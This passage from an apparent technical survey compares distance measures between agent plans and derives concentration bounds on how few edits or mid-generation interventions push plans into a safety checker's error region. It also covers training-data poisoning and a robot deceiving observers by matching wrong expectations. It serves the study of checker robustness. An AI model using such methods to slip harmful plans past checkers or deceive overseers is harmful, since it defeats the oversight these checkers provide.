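Each extra step in the longer plan counts as a full difference of 1. A variant instead assumes the agent stays in the shorter plan's final state and compares the longer plan's remaining states with that state.

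Nguyen and colleagues illustrate these measures with a small problem in which the fact r₁ holds at the start and the goal is to make r₃ and r₄ true. One plan uses actions a₁, a₂ and a₃, and a second uses a₁, a₂ and a₄. They share two of the four actions that appear in either plan, so their action-set distance is 0.5. Their causal-link distance is 4/7. A third plan shares no action with the first, so the action-set distance between those two is 1. Their state-sequence distance is lower because the states they visit have facts in common. It is 13/18, or about 0.72, under the standard measure and 0.5 under the variant.

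The three measures need different information. Comparing action sets requires only the plans. Comparing state sequences requires a simulator, but it also works between a fixed list of steps and a program that reacts to what it finds. Comparing causal links requires a model of what each action requires and produces.

### Comparing when plans reach their goals

In *Bridging the Gap between Structural and Semantic Similarity in Diverse Planning*, Abdelwahed, Espasa and colleagues (2023) argue that existing measures rely too much on a plan's structure. One of their alternatives compares the order and timing of subgoals. It turns each plan into a string with one character per step, a letter if the step achieves a subgoal and X if it doesn't. The distance is the Hamming distance between the strings divided by the length of the longer one.

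The test used 15-step plans for moving crates between depots. Two of the plans were identical except that one used truck0 and the other truck1. The truck's name appeared in nine of the 15 actions, so the plans shared 6 of 24 distinct actions and their action-set distance was 0.75. Their subgoal-order distance was 0. Another pair contained the same actions, but one plan put down a crate later. Their action-set distance was 0, but five of the 15 characters differed, so their subgoal-order distance was 0.33.

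Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the first pair equivalent and the second meaningfully different, and only the subgoal measure fully agrees with them. However, they chose the pairs as illustrations and had no one else judge them. They also acknowledge that whether plans that differ only in their resources should count as identical is subjective. Plans that differ only in which truck they use can usually count as identical, but the choice of object matters a great deal when a plan deletes /data/tax/2019 instead of /data/tmp/2019, which also replaces one named object with another.

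### The measures on the disk-space server

Suppose an agent wants to free the space used by a folder of tax records. One plan backs up the folder and then empties it. Another takes the same two actions in the reverse order, and the backup command runs without an error even though the folder is empty. The first plan leaves a copy of the records and the second loses them for good, but both contain the same actions, so their action-set distance is 0.

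The two plans do differ in their causal links. In the first plan, the initial state supplies the records to both the backup and the deletion, and the deletion supplies free space to the goal. In the second, the backup has no records to read, so the link from the initial state to the backup is missing. The plans share two of the three links, which gives a distance of 0.33.

The opposite problem arises when one plan deletes a folder and another moves it to one that the server empties every night. The plans share no actions or causal links, so both distances are 1, but both plans leave the server in the same state by the next morning.

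The table compares these pairs with three changes to the earlier 20-step plan. It assumes that every state contains 100 facts that the change doesn't affect, that each step of the 20-step plan has two causal links, and that the only subgoal is to free enough space.

| Change | Correct verdict | Action set | Causal links | State sequence | Subgoal order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 14 deletes the tax records instead of a temporary folder | changes | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.007 | 0 |
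| The backup comes after the deletion | changes | 0 | 0.33 | 0.019 | 1 |
| Steps 1 and 14, which delete temporary folders, swap places | same | 0 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |
| Equivalent commands replace all 20 steps | same | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| The plan moves the folder to one emptied nightly instead of deleting it | same | 1 | 1 | 0.020 | 1 |

A safe and useful budget would exclude the first two changes and allow the other three, but no column makes such a budget possible. Even the state-sequence distance, which looks the most promising because it depends on what the plans do, is nearly twice as large for swapping two harmless deletions as for destroying the tax records. Swapping the deletions leaves the states different for 13 steps, while the tax records are missing for only the last seven steps of the plan, and the formula doesn't include anything after the plan ends.

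The state-sequence distance also depends on how many facts someone chose to include in the states. If the states contain only the three facts that matter to the backup example (the records are on the server, a copy exists, the space is free), the distance between the two orders is 0.75 instead of 0.019. Each irrelevant fact added to the states lowers the distance and makes losing the records look like a smaller change.

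The subgoal measure gives the plan that deletes the tax records a distance of 0 because both plans free the space at the same step. It misses the difference between them because keeping the records is a constraint that nobody listed as a subgoal.

### Do the distances match people's expectations?

In *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) tested whether the first three distances predict how people judge a robot's plan. They asked whether each action was explicable, meaning it fitted the observer's expectations.

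Twenty licensed drivers watched simulations of an autonomous car carrying out 40 plans and marked each action as explicable or not. A plan's score was the share of its actions that a driver marked explicable. The drivers also answered eight questions about how such a car should behave, and all 20 agreed that it should signal before changing lanes. The researchers used the answers to model the plans people expect. They then measured all three distances from each plan to the closest expected plan and trained statistical models to predict the scores.

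The best model explained 90% of the variation in scores for the car and 75% for a delivery robot, compared with 54% and 31% for a linear model. The high figures may overstate how well the model predicts scores for new plans. Kulkarni and colleagues don't say whether they tested it on plans kept out of training, and the 159 car scores cover only 40 plans, few enough for a flexible model to memorise. The experiment also can't show which of the three distances predicts scores best, because all three went into the same model.

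One example shows that comparing action sets isn't enough. A car changes lanes by making three small moves to the left. The plan is explicable if the car switches on its indicator before the moves, but not if it does so after them. Both versions contain the same actions, so the action-set distance between them is 0, as it is for the two backup plans.

A test on new problems gives better evidence that the distances are useful together. Kulkarni and colleagues used the trained model to guide a planner towards explicable plans. Ten people rated these plans higher than the optimal plans on all 13 new driving problems. People also preferred the explicable plans for the delivery robot, in which it carried a drink and an electronic device on separate trips, although carrying both on one tray would have been more efficient.

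In the delivery task, the expected plan was also the safer one. That won't always be true, since people can expect a routine clean-up command that happens to destroy something important. Kulkarni and colleagues raise the possibility that a robot could deceive people by conforming to their wrong expectations. A checker that accepted any plan close to the expected one could be deceived this way.

### Distance by consequence

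The remaining option is to ask how much difference two plans make to what happens afterwards. Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup defined a distance of this kind in 2004, the *bisimulation metric*. It applies to Markov decision processes, models in which every action in every state has a reward and a probability distribution over the next state. Two states are close if each action earns similar rewards in both and leads to states that are themselves close:

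d(s, t) = maxₐ [ |R(s, a) − R(t, a)| + γ · W(s, a, t) ]

R(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s. The discount γ is a number below 1 that makes later differences count for less. W is the distance between the two distributions of next states, measured as the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. If the outcome of each action is certain, W is the distance d between the two next states. The definition refers to itself, but it has exactly one solution because γ is below 1.

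The distance d(s, t) between two states is always at least the difference in their values, so |V(s) − V(t)| ≤ d(s, t), where V(s) is the total discounted reward that the best possible behaviour can earn from state s. We can compare two plans by taking the distance between the states they end in.

Suppose the company gains 1 unit for each day on which it could produce the tax records, and γ is 0.99 per day. Let s be the state in which the records exist and t the state in which they are gone. If nothing can bring them back, the two states differ by 1 unit today and are just as far apart tomorrow, so

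d = 1 + 0.99d, which gives d = 100.

If a backup system restores missing folders every night, the states are identical from the next day and d is 1. If restoring them takes a week, d is about 6.8. Swapping two temporary-folder deletions gives a distance of 0 because the final states are the same. The metric therefore assigns a large distance to the harmful change and a small one to the harmless change, which none of the earlier measures did.

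Damage adds to the distance every day until it is repaired, so irreversible damage keeps adding to it. That is why the distance jumps when one step of a plan changes. Any other distance based on consequences must make a similar jump, because the loss happens all at once. The agent could reach an intermediate distance by gambling, since a 1% chance of losing the records has a distance of 1, but it can't do so with a fixed sequence of actions whose outcomes are certain.

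The distance between moving the nightly-emptied folder and deleting it depends on which actions the metric considers. Until midnight, an agent can still retrieve the records by moving the folder back. The bisimulation metric takes the maximum over all actions, including that one, so it puts the two plans 100 units apart. A later variant compares states under one fixed way of behaving. If everyone leaves the folder alone, the plans differ for only a day, and the variant gives a distance of 1.

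The metric also needs someone to supply the rewards and a model of what every command does. If the rewards leave out the tax records, the distance between the harmless plan and the plan that destroys the records is 0, as it was under the subgoal measure.

### Which measure can do which job?

For images, a small perturbation keeps the label fixed, limits the attacker and supplies the geometry for theorems. Among distances between plans, only distance by consequence keeps the label fixed within a useful radius. Suppose breaking the rule about records always lowers V by at least 50 compared with a safe plan. Then no plan less than 50 away from that safe plan can break the rule. But this guarantee requires the rewards and the model, and anyone who has those could judge the new plan directly. Similarly, a perfect distance between images is provably as hard to build as a perfect classifier.

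If distance is measured by comparing state sequences, two plans are guaranteed to have the same label only at distance 0, and only if the state description includes everything the labeling rule depends on. Comparing action sets doesn't guarantee the same label even at distance 0. Comparing causal links distinguishes the two backup plans, but it gives the tax deletion a far smaller distance than a harmless complete rewrite.

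Counting changed steps is a sensible way to limit an intruder who can alter one line of a stored script before it runs. Action-set distance would be a bad choice there because it counts reordered steps as no change, and reordering is enough to lose the records. A planner that writes its own plans has no such limit unless someone tells it to stay near an approved plan.

If distance is measured by how much a plan's consequences change, the effect of a small budget depends on which plan the attacker starts from. An attacker who starts from a safe plan cannot reach any seriously harmful one, and so can do little more than trigger false alarms. If the starting plan is harmful and the checker correctly rejects it, the attacker may rewrite every step as long as the harm remains. This second test is more useful for a safety checker and much closer to what a malware writer does.

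Counting changed steps is the most convenient measure for geometric arguments. It treats a plan as a row of positions that an attacker can change one at a time, which suits theorems about how many changes it takes to reach an error. When distance is measured by consequences, the steps can't be treated independently. Whether the deletion in the backup example does any harm depends on what came before it, and changing a single step can produce the largest possible distance. A proof that most plans are a few edits from an error would therefore show very little about how far they are from an error when distance is measured by consequences.

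## Do concentration-of-measure bounds hold for sequences of discrete choices?

If we measure distance by counting changed steps, we can ask how many changes separate a typical plan from an error. The concentration theorems that researchers first applied to images don't directly give this number, because they assume inputs drawn evenly from a sphere or from a bell-shaped distribution, and a list of commands fits neither. Other theorems cover discrete sequences built from any set of commands, but most require the steps to be independent, or nearly so.

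### Strings of fair coin flips

The simplest case is a string of n bits, each set to 0 or 1 by a fair coin flip. Such a string could represent a plan with n optional steps, each of which the agent includes or leaves out at random. With n = 1,000, the average number of ones is 500 and the standard deviation is about 16, so nearly every string has between 450 and 550 ones.

Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict on every 1,000-bit string with 463 ones or fewer, and the right verdict on all others. It is then wrong on about 1% of strings. A typical string has about 500 ones, so an attacker can cause an error by changing 37 of them to zeros. That is a small change, since two random strings differ in about 500 positions.

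*Harper's isoperimetric inequality* shows that no other error region of this size would make the attacker's job harder. An isoperimetric inequality identifies the shape with the smallest boundary for its size, such as a circle in the plane. Lawrence Harper showed in 1966 that for bit strings this shape is a Hamming ball, the set of all strings within some number of flips of a central string. The strings with at most 463 ones form a Hamming ball around the all-zeros string, so any other region with the same probability has at least as many strings within one flip of it. Adding those strings gives a larger region, and the inequality can be applied again for each further flip the attacker may make. So at least half of all strings are within 37 flips of an error, whichever 1% of strings the checker gets wrong.

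Diochnos and colleagues turned a 1967 refinement of this inequality into a limit on every classifier. Let μ be the share of strings that the classifier gets wrong, and μ′ the share that an attacker wants to have within reach of an error. For large n, the attacker needs at most about

r = √n · [Φ⁻¹(μ′) − Φ⁻¹(μ)] / 2

flips. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on the standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33. Going from 1% to one half therefore takes fewer than 1.17√n flips, and going from 1% to 99% takes about twice as many. For strings of any length, they prove a looser limit of 1.52√n flips to reach one half.

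Many error regions are far closer than this. If the checker errs whenever the first seven bits are all 0, slightly under 1% of strings are errors, but every string is within seven flips of one, however long the strings are. The inequality gives the greatest distance a designer could hope to achieve by choosing where the errors go.

### Independent steps with any odds

Real steps have more than two options, and some options are more common than others. A *product distribution* allows for this. It draws each step independently of the others, and every position may have its own list of options and its own odds. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, apply a bound that holds for any product distribution, in a form due to the mathematician Michel Talagrand:

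μ(S_b) ≥ 1 − exp(−b²/n) / μ(S)

S is any set of sequences, μ(S) is its probability, and S_b is the set of all sequences that can be turned into a member of S by changing at most b steps. The number of options per step doesn't appear in the bound, so the same bound holds for a plan whose steps are each chosen from 50 commands as for a string of bits.

The proof uses f(x), the number of steps that must change to bring the sequence x into S. If we reveal the steps of a random sequence one at a time and update the expected value of f after each one, no update exceeds 1, because the steps are independent and changing one step changes f by at most 1. The updates average zero and mostly cancel, as random noise does in the linear classifier, so f usually ends within a few multiples of √n of its average, a. By McDiarmid's inequality, the probability that f falls t or more below its average is at most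 exp(−2t²/n), and the same limit applies above the average.

Since f is 0 on S, a random sequence falls a full a below the average with probability μ(S). McDiarmid's inequality then gives μ(S) ≤ exp(−2a²/n), or

a ≤ √(n · ln(1/μ(S)) / 2).

If S has a probability of 1%, the average distance to it is at most 1.52√n. Random variation alone puts one sequence in a hundred in S, so S can't be far beyond the range of that variation. For all but a fraction δ of sequences, the distance to S exceeds the average by at most √(n · ln(1/δ) / 2) changes. These two limits add up to at most √(n · ln(1/(μ(S)δ))), which is the bound above solved for b.

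### The bound for short plans and long logs

If the checker errs on 1% of sequences and the target is one half, the bound requires exp(−b²/n) to be at most 0.005, so b must be at least √(n · ln 200), or about 2.30√n. The table uses the same 1% error rate throughout and rounds b up to whole steps.

| Length n | Half of all sequences, fair bits | Half, any independent steps | 99%, any independent steps |
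|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6 | 11 | 14 |
| 1,000 | 37 | 73 | 96 |
| 100,000 | 368 | 728 | 960 |

The bound is weak for short plans but gets stronger as the number of steps, n, grows. For the 20-step disk-space plan, it guarantees only that half of all plans are within 11 changed steps of an error, and replacing 11 of 20 steps more or less produces a new plan. For a log of 100,000 actions, the bound is 728 changes, less than 1% of the total. As a share of all steps, the bound is 2.30/√n, which drops below 1% at about 53,000 steps.

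However, the bound is strong only relative to length. The number of changes grows with n, so the bound doesn't help an intruder who can alter only one line of a script. Theorems about image classifiers often express the same result as a perturbation that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, because they use a scale where the largest possible distance is about 1.

The bound also holds for edit distance. Every substitution counts as an edit, so a sequence within b substitutions of an error is within b edits of one. A similar bound holds for some sequences whose steps are not independent. For example, if an agent does a fixed set of n tasks in a uniformly random order, the steps are dependent because no task can appear twice. Mahloujifar and colleagues list such orderings among the spaces that concentrate under Hamming distance.

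The proof works for any set of sequences, so S doesn't have to be the error region. If S is the set of harmful plans that the checker accepts, the bound limits how far a typical plan is from such a plan. If S is the set of all harmful plans, the bound doesn't depend on the checker. For example, if 1% of random 1,000-step plans are harmful, at least half of all such plans are within 73 changes of a harmful one. A budget of 73 changes therefore doesn't guarantee that a plan's true label stays the same.

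A checker's training data may satisfy the independence condition better than the plans it checks, because researchers often assume that training examples are drawn independently. Under that assumption, a training set is a sequence of independent choices. Mahloujifar and colleagues use this to prove that an attacker can corrupt a classifier by replacing some of its training examples with other correctly labeled ones. Suppose that with 100,000 random examples, a deterministic training method has a 1% chance of producing a checker that misjudges one particular plan. An attacker who first sees the whole training set can raise this chance to 99% by replacing at most 960 examples.

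### When errors are very rare

A designer might hope to escape the bound by making the checker more accurate, but this helps surprisingly little. For a target of one half, b is √(n · ln(2/μ(S))), which depends only on the square root of a logarithm of the error rate. With 100,000 independent steps, the bound gives these values:

| Share of sequences that the checker gets wrong | Changes that bring half of all sequences to an error |
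|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 728 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,105 |
| 1 in a billion | 1,464 |

Making the checker ten million times more accurate only doubles the upper limit on the number of changes. The actual number may be smaller, but no design can guarantee a larger one.

The result changes if the error rate falls exponentially with the length of the plan. Suppose μ(S) = exp(−cn) for some constant c. Then

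b = √(n · (cn + ln 2)),

which for long sequences is close to √c · n. With c = 0.01, b is about 10% of the steps at every length. It is 104 for 1,000 steps and about 10,000 for 100,000 steps, so lengthening the sequence no longer makes the relative change smaller. Mahloujifar and colleagues show that the change stays a vanishing share of the sequence as long as the error rate falls more slowly than exponentially.

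Some exponentially rare error regions really are that far away, so the problem is not just a weakness of the proof. If a checker errs only on bit strings in which at most 43% of the bits are ones, its error rate falls exponentially with n. A typical string is half ones, so an attacker must flip about 7% of its bits. In a more extreme case, the checker errs on exactly one plan, and the agent picks each step uniformly at random from 50 commands. A random plan matches the bad one at one step in 50 on average, so an attacker must change about 98% of its steps.

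Which case applies depends on what causes the errors. If a single unusual command can make the checker err, the error rate rises with n because longer plans are more likely to contain one. If an error requires a fixed proportion of the steps to contribute, the rate can fall exponentially with n. A low error rate on short plans doesn't distinguish between these causes, so it is weak evidence of how close errors will be in long plans.

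### When steps depend on earlier steps

The steps of a useful plan are not independent. An agent that mounts a disk, for example, is likely to write to it soon. In the proof above, revealing one step could change the expected distance to S by at most 1. If that step also changes the odds of a thousand later steps, the expected distance can change by much more.

Kontorovich and Ramanan measured this kind of influence with *mixing coefficients*. Kontorovich and Ramanan (2008), in *Concentration Inequalities for Dependent Random Variables via the Martingale Method*, compare two histories that agree up to step i − 1 and differ at step i. They then ask how much the difference changes the probabilities of what happens from step j onwards. The coefficient η_ij is the largest change in the probability of any such event, over all pairs of histories. It is 0 if step i has no influence that late and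 1 if the rest of the sequence can always reveal which choice was made. For each step i, they add up the coefficients for all later steps, and the bound uses the largest total:

H = maxᵢ (1 + η_i,i+1 + η_i,i+2 + … + η_i,n)

The 1 stands for the step's own effect on the distance, and the other terms limit its effect through later steps. If f changes by at most 1 whenever one step changes, and a is again its average, then

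Pr(|f − a| ≥ t) ≤ 2 · exp(−t² / (2nH²)).

With independent steps, H is 1 and f varies by a few multiples of √n, as before. Dependence widens this range by a factor of H. If influence fades quickly enough that H stays bounded as n grows, the distance to a 1% error region still grows only in proportion to √n.

In a Markov chain, where each step depends only on the one before it, H has a simple limit. Let θ be the most that changing the current step can alter the probabilities for the next one. The current step's influence on later steps is then at most θ, θ², θ³ and so on, so H is at most 1/(1 − θ). For example, if half the time an agent ignores its previous command and picks the next one using fixed probabilities, θ is at most 0.5 and H is at most 2. If it does this only one time in ten, H can be as high as 10.

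Applying the two stages of the earlier proof to this inequality gives b = 4.92 · H · √n for a 1% error region and a target of one half.

| | 1,000 steps | 100,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| H = 1 (independent) | 156 | 1,556 |
| H = 2 | 312 | 3,112 |
| H = 10 | no limit below 1,000 | 15,560 |

The first row is about twice the earlier bound for independent steps because, as Kontorovich and Ramanan point out, their constants are not the best possible. Even so, moderate dependence makes the guarantee much weaker. With H = 10, an attacker might have to change nearly 16% of the actions in a log of 100,000.

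A similar result covers agents whose visible commands depend on a hidden state. Suppose an agent moves between phases such as inspecting, backing up and cleaning, and the odds of each command depend only on the current phase. This is a hidden Markov chain. Kontorovich and Ramanan prove that the mixing of the hidden phases controls the mixing of the visible commands, so the bound applies if earlier phases soon have little influence on later ones. It won't help much if the agent stays in one phase for most of the log.

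Concentration can hold even when H is large. Random orderings of n tasks concentrate, with distances proportional to √n, but the mixing bound is useless for them. Choosing one task instead of another affects which tasks can appear later, and the choice at the first step gives H = 1 + n/2, or 501 for 1,000 tasks. Because H takes the worst case over all histories, even a very rare choice with lasting effects can make the bound useless.

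### Plans that fall into separate clusters

Concentration can also fail completely. Suppose 1% of a company's server plans are for Windows and the rest are for Linux, and the two kinds share no commands. The checker learned only from Linux plans, so it judges every Linux plan correctly and every Windows plan wrongly.

The error region, which here consists of the Windows plans, has a probability of 1%, as in the earlier examples, but every Linux plan differs from every Windows plan at all n steps. Changing 73 steps of a 1,000-step Linux plan, or even 999, doesn't produce an error. The share of plans within b changes of an error therefore stays at 1% until b equals n. The theorem doesn't apply because the first command depends on the kind of server and determines which commands can follow. This makes every mixing coefficient from that step 1, so H equals n.

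Splitting into clusters protects only the plans in clusters that have no errors. If the steps of a Linux plan are independent once we know it is for Linux, the product bound applies within the Linux cluster. If a checker gets 1% of Linux plans wrong, at least half of the Linux plans are within 73 changes of an error. We can't tell from the overall error rate whether any cluster is free of errors, because a rate of 1% could come from one bad cluster or from a few errors in every cluster.

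Real plans probably form many clusters, since plans for different tasks use different tools, files and commands. Applying the bound would require knowing the checker's error rate within each cluster and how strongly the steps there depend on each other. An error rate averaged over all tasks and a count of the steps are not enough.

### Steering a process as it runs

A different theorem needs no mixing condition because it defines a small change differently. Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, consider a process that generates a sequence one step at a time, drawing each step at random from a distribution that depends on all the earlier steps. An attacker sees each step as it is drawn and may replace it with another that could have occurred there, which counts as one intervention. The process then draws the later steps from the history that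 includes the replacement.

Suppose the process ends in S with probability ε without interference. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker can raise this probability to 1 − δ with a number of interventions proportional to √(n · ln(1/(εδ))). This holds for any discrete random process, however strongly its steps depend on each other.

The attacker's method relies on p, the probability that the process will end in S given the steps so far. At each step, the attacker follows three rules that use a small number λ:

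- If some available step would raise p by a factor of at least e^λ, choose the step that raises it most.
- Otherwise, if the proposed step would lower p by a factor of at least e^λ, replace it with the best available step.
- Otherwise, let the proposed step stand.

If the attacker knows p exactly, this method always succeeds. The second rule blocks any step that would reduce p to 0, and by the end p must be either 0 or 1, so it is 1.

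The number of interventions stays small because each one makes a definite amount of progress. The logarithm of p must rise from ln ε to 0. Every intervention is worth at least λ on this scale, while the random variation that the attacker lets through costs at most λ²/2 per step on average. If K is the number of interventions and E[K] its average, then

λ · E[K] − nλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/ε).

The best λ is √(2 · ln(1/ε) / n), which gives E[K] ≤ √(2n · ln(1/ε)). For ε = 0.01, the bound is 3.03√n, or about 96 interventions for 1,000 steps and 960 for 100,000.

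### One intervention can change every later step

A single intervention can change many steps of a plan. Suppose an agent for the company with Linux and Windows servers writes each plan one command at a time. The attacker wants a Windows plan, because the checker misjudges those, and p starts at 0.01. Replacing the first Linux command with a Windows command raises p to 1, because the agent then writes the rest of a Windows plan without further intervention. The finished plan differs at every step from the Linux plan the agent would otherwise have written.

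The theorem doesn't contradict the failure of concentration in this example, because it applies to an attacker who can intervene while the agent is still choosing. Turning a finished Linux plan into a Windows plan still requires changing n steps. When the steps are independent, intervening during the choice is equivalent to editing the finished plan, because an intervention doesn't affect later steps and the final sequence differs from the original only where the attacker intervened.

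Counting interventions makes most sense when each one takes separate effort. Etesami and colleagues apply their theorem to protocols in which n computers each send one message to produce a random bit that none of them should control. An attacker who sees each message before deciding whether to corrupt its sender can force the bit by corrupting roughly √n computers. For an agent, the comparable attacker would intercept commands as the agent issues them. The theorem also allows steps to be weighted by how hard they are to override, provided the squares of the weights add up to n.

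This changes which plans a checker counts as close to an error. After an early intervention, the agent may pursue a different task, use different tools and leave the server in a different state. A checker that limits the number of changed steps would not count the final plan as a small variation on the original, but a person who reviewed only the intervention might see a single reasonable command.

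### Finding the error, not just proving that it exists

The product bound proves that nearby errors exist but doesn't give a practical way to find them. In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed that for product distributions, an attack can find an error within roughly √n changes, in time polynomial in n, if the classifier's error rate doesn't shrink as n grows. Under these conditions, a defender can't rely on the search taking too long.

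Their method intervenes when a step would change p by at least a fixed amount. That works badly when p is already tiny, because a step can reduce it to 0 without changing it by that amount. Etesami and colleagues solved this by measuring changes in p as ratios, which is why their rules multiply and divide by e^λ, so their attack also works for much rarer errors.

Both attacks require two kinds of access, called oracles. The attacker must be able to sample possible next steps from any point in the process and test whether a finished sequence is in S. Someone who can rerun an agent from any partial plan can do the first. Testing is harder if S is the error region, because the attacker must know the correct verdict on each finished plan. For the disk-space server, a simulator might supply that verdict by checking whether the tax records survive.

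The attacker doesn't know p exactly, but can estimate it by generating many completions of the current plan and counting how many end in S. If p is one in a million, this takes millions of completions. The running time is polynomial in the plan's length, 1/ε and 1/δ, so the method is practical only if errors are not too rare. If errors have probability exp(−cn), the running time grows exponentially with n and the number of interventions grows linearly.

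Searching at random near the original sequence usually fails. Suppose an attacker starts with a string of 1,000 bits that has 516 ones and wants one with fewer than 500. Changing 17 ones to zeros is enough, but flipping 17 random bits typically changes the number of ones by only about 4, because most of the flips cancel. Etesami and colleagues extend this idea to prove that algorithms need exponentially many tests in some cases if they choose all their tests in advance or test only sequences close to the original. Their own method does neither. It decides whether to change the current step by testing random completions, which may be far from the original sequence.

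### Measurements on real images

Whether these bounds matter in practice depends on how real data are distributed. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph tend to have similar colours, so photographs don't follow a product distribution. Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, developed the first general method for estimating concentration from a sample of images.

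Their method looks for an error region that is hard to reach. It can't examine every region, so it searches among simple shapes, such as everything outside a chosen number of boxes. The shape must contain at least a required share of the images, with as few images as possible within the attacker's allowed distance of it. If the search finds a shape with few images near it, a classifier could in principle make all its errors there and resist attacks on most other images. Mahloujifar and colleagues prove that the estimate approaches the true value if the number of images and the complexity of the shapes increase together at suitable rates.

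The result is an estimated lower bound on *intrinsic robustness*, the greatest robustness possible for a classifier with at least a given error rate. In most tests on standard image datasets, this estimate was far above the robustness of the best trained models, so concentration couldn't be the only reason those models were vulnerable.

Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, got a stronger result with a simpler shape, the half-space. A half-space contains every point on one side of a flat boundary, and a short formula gives its distance from any image. For CIFAR-10 images and the usual limit of 8/255 per coordinate, their method raised the estimated lower bound on intrinsic robustness from about 82% to above 93%. At the error rate they assumed, concentration alone puts fewer than 7% of images within the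 attacker's reach. They conclude that concentration is not the main cause of adversarial examples on the image collections they tested.

Mahloujifar and colleagues also cite an earlier measurement on MNIST digits, which found a region containing 1% of the images whose average straight-line distance from the others was 6.59. That is nearly a quarter of 28, the greatest possible distance between two MNIST images. These results show that error regions far from most images exist, but not that any training method can produce a classifier whose errors all fall in them. Trained models may have errors much closer to typical images than concentration requires.

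### What a measurement on plans would need

These measurements are on images, so they don't settle the question for texts or plans. With 50 commands, there are about 10³⁴ possible 20-step plans, so even a sample of a million would contain few close neighbours. Comparing sampled plans with each other would therefore make errors look further away than they are. The image methods avoid this problem by using regions with a simple distance formula, and such regions exist for action logs too. For example, the distance from a log to the set of logs with more than k deletions is the number of extra deletions needed to exceed k.

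Counting one type of action can rule out concentration for a set of logs. Suppose 10% of the actions in logs of 100,000 steps are deletions. If the steps were independent, the number of deletions would average 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 95, and a log would need only about 220 more deletions than average to be in the top 1%. If real logs range from 2,000 deletions to 20,000 because the agents were doing different jobs, a typical log may be thousands of changes away from the top 1%. A narrow range would not prove concentration, because the logs could still form clusters that use different commands but delete equally often.

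## How many edits separate a typical input from the decision boundary?

Another explanation of adversarial examples starts from the decision boundary, the surface in image space where a classifier's answer changes. For a linear classifier with score w·x + b, the straight-line distance from an image x to that surface is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖. If this distance is short, a small perturbation can change the label. Nothing lies between two neighbouring plans, so the boundary of a plan checker consists of pairs of plans that differ in one step and get different verdicts. The distance from a plan to the boundary is the smallest number of edits that changes its verdict.

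### Sensitivity

The *sensitivity* of a checker at a plan is the number of positions where changing only that step changes the verdict. A string of n bits has n neighbours, so the average sensitivity divided by n is the share of neighbouring pairs that lie on opposite sides of the boundary.

Some verdicts change only when several steps change together. If a plan copies the tax records to two disks and then deletes the originals, removing one of the copying steps is harmless, but removing both loses the records. *Block sensitivity* covers these cases by counting the largest number of non-overlapping groups of positions such that changing any one group changes the verdict. A single position counts as a group, so block sensitivity is never below sensitivity. If a plan of n steps has k such groups, the smallest contains at most n/k steps, so the boundary is at most n/k edits away.

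Suppose one command toggles write protection on the tax folder, and each step of a plan either issues this command or does nothing. The folder starts out protected, so it ends up protected exactly when the plan issues the command an even number of times. This rule is called *parity*, and changing any single step changes whether the folder ends up protected.

*Majority* answers yes when more than half of the bits are 1. With 1,001 bits, a single flip can change the answer only if the string has 500 or 501 ones, as about 5% of strings do. Those strings have a sensitivity of 501 and all the others have 0, so the average is about 25. The average distance to the boundary is about 13 flips, and for long strings of n bits it grows as 0.4√n.

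*Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (Hahn and Rofin, 2024) compares these two rules with a third that depends only on the first bit. The table gives the values for 1,001 random bits.

| Rule | Average sensitivity | Strings one flip from the boundary | Average distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity | 1,001 | all | 1 |
| Majority | 25 | 5% | 13 |
| First bit | 1 | all | 1 |

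The first-bit rule has the lowest average sensitivity, yet every string is one flip from its boundary. A random flip has a 1 in 1,001 chance of changing the answer, but an attacker who knows which bit matters can always change it. The 20-step disk-space plan is similar because the folder that step 14 deletes can determine the verdict by itself. Low average sensitivity therefore doesn't protect a checker from an attacker who chooses the edit.

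### Must some steps be decisive?

The *influence* of a position is the probability that flipping it changes the answer on a random string. The influences add up to the average sensitivity. Every position has an influence of 1 under parity and about 0.025 under majority with 1,001 bits. Under the first-bit rule, the first position has an influence of 1 and the others have an influence of 0.

If a rule answers yes on half of all strings, its influences must add up to at least 1, so at least one position has an influence of 1/n or more. Jeff Kahn, Gil Kalai and Nathan Linial proved a stronger result in 1988. If a rule answers yes on a share p of strings, some position has an influence of at least

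c · p(1 − p) · ln(n) / n,

where c is a positive constant that doesn't depend on the rule or on n. No rule can spread its influence so evenly that every position falls below this level.

The theorem's bound is too weak to show that plans have decisive steps. For n = 1,000 and p = 0.5, it is only 0.0017c, far less than the influence of every position under majority. The theorem is more useful for groups of positions. By applying it repeatedly, Kahn, Kalai and Linial showed that when p is one half, some group of slightly more than n/ln(n) positions, a vanishing share of the total, can almost always force the answer. An attacker who sees the whole sequence before choosing where to edit needs only about √n changes. The group is larger because its members are fixed before anyone knows the other bits, as they would be for an intruder who controls certain scheduled steps.

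Ehud Friedgut proved in 1998 that if a rule has average sensitivity K, some rule that looks at no more than exp(CK/ε) positions, for a constant C, gives the same answer on all but a share ε of strings. If a checker's average sensitivity stays bounded as plans get longer, a limited number of steps therefore determines nearly all its verdicts. Both theorems assume independent fair bits, and the few harmful plans could all fall within the share ε where the two rules disagree.

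### How sensitive are ordinary language tasks?

Replacing words at random mostly produces nonsense, so sensitivity needs a different definition for text. Hahn, Jurafsky and Futrell (2021) propose one in *Sensitivity as a Complexity Measure for Sequence Classification Tasks* and apply it to 15 language tasks. For each group of positions in a sentence, they used XLNet, a language model that can fill gaps in any order, to generate ten replacements that fit the surrounding words. They then labelled the resulting sentences with a strong model of the task, usually RoBERTa.

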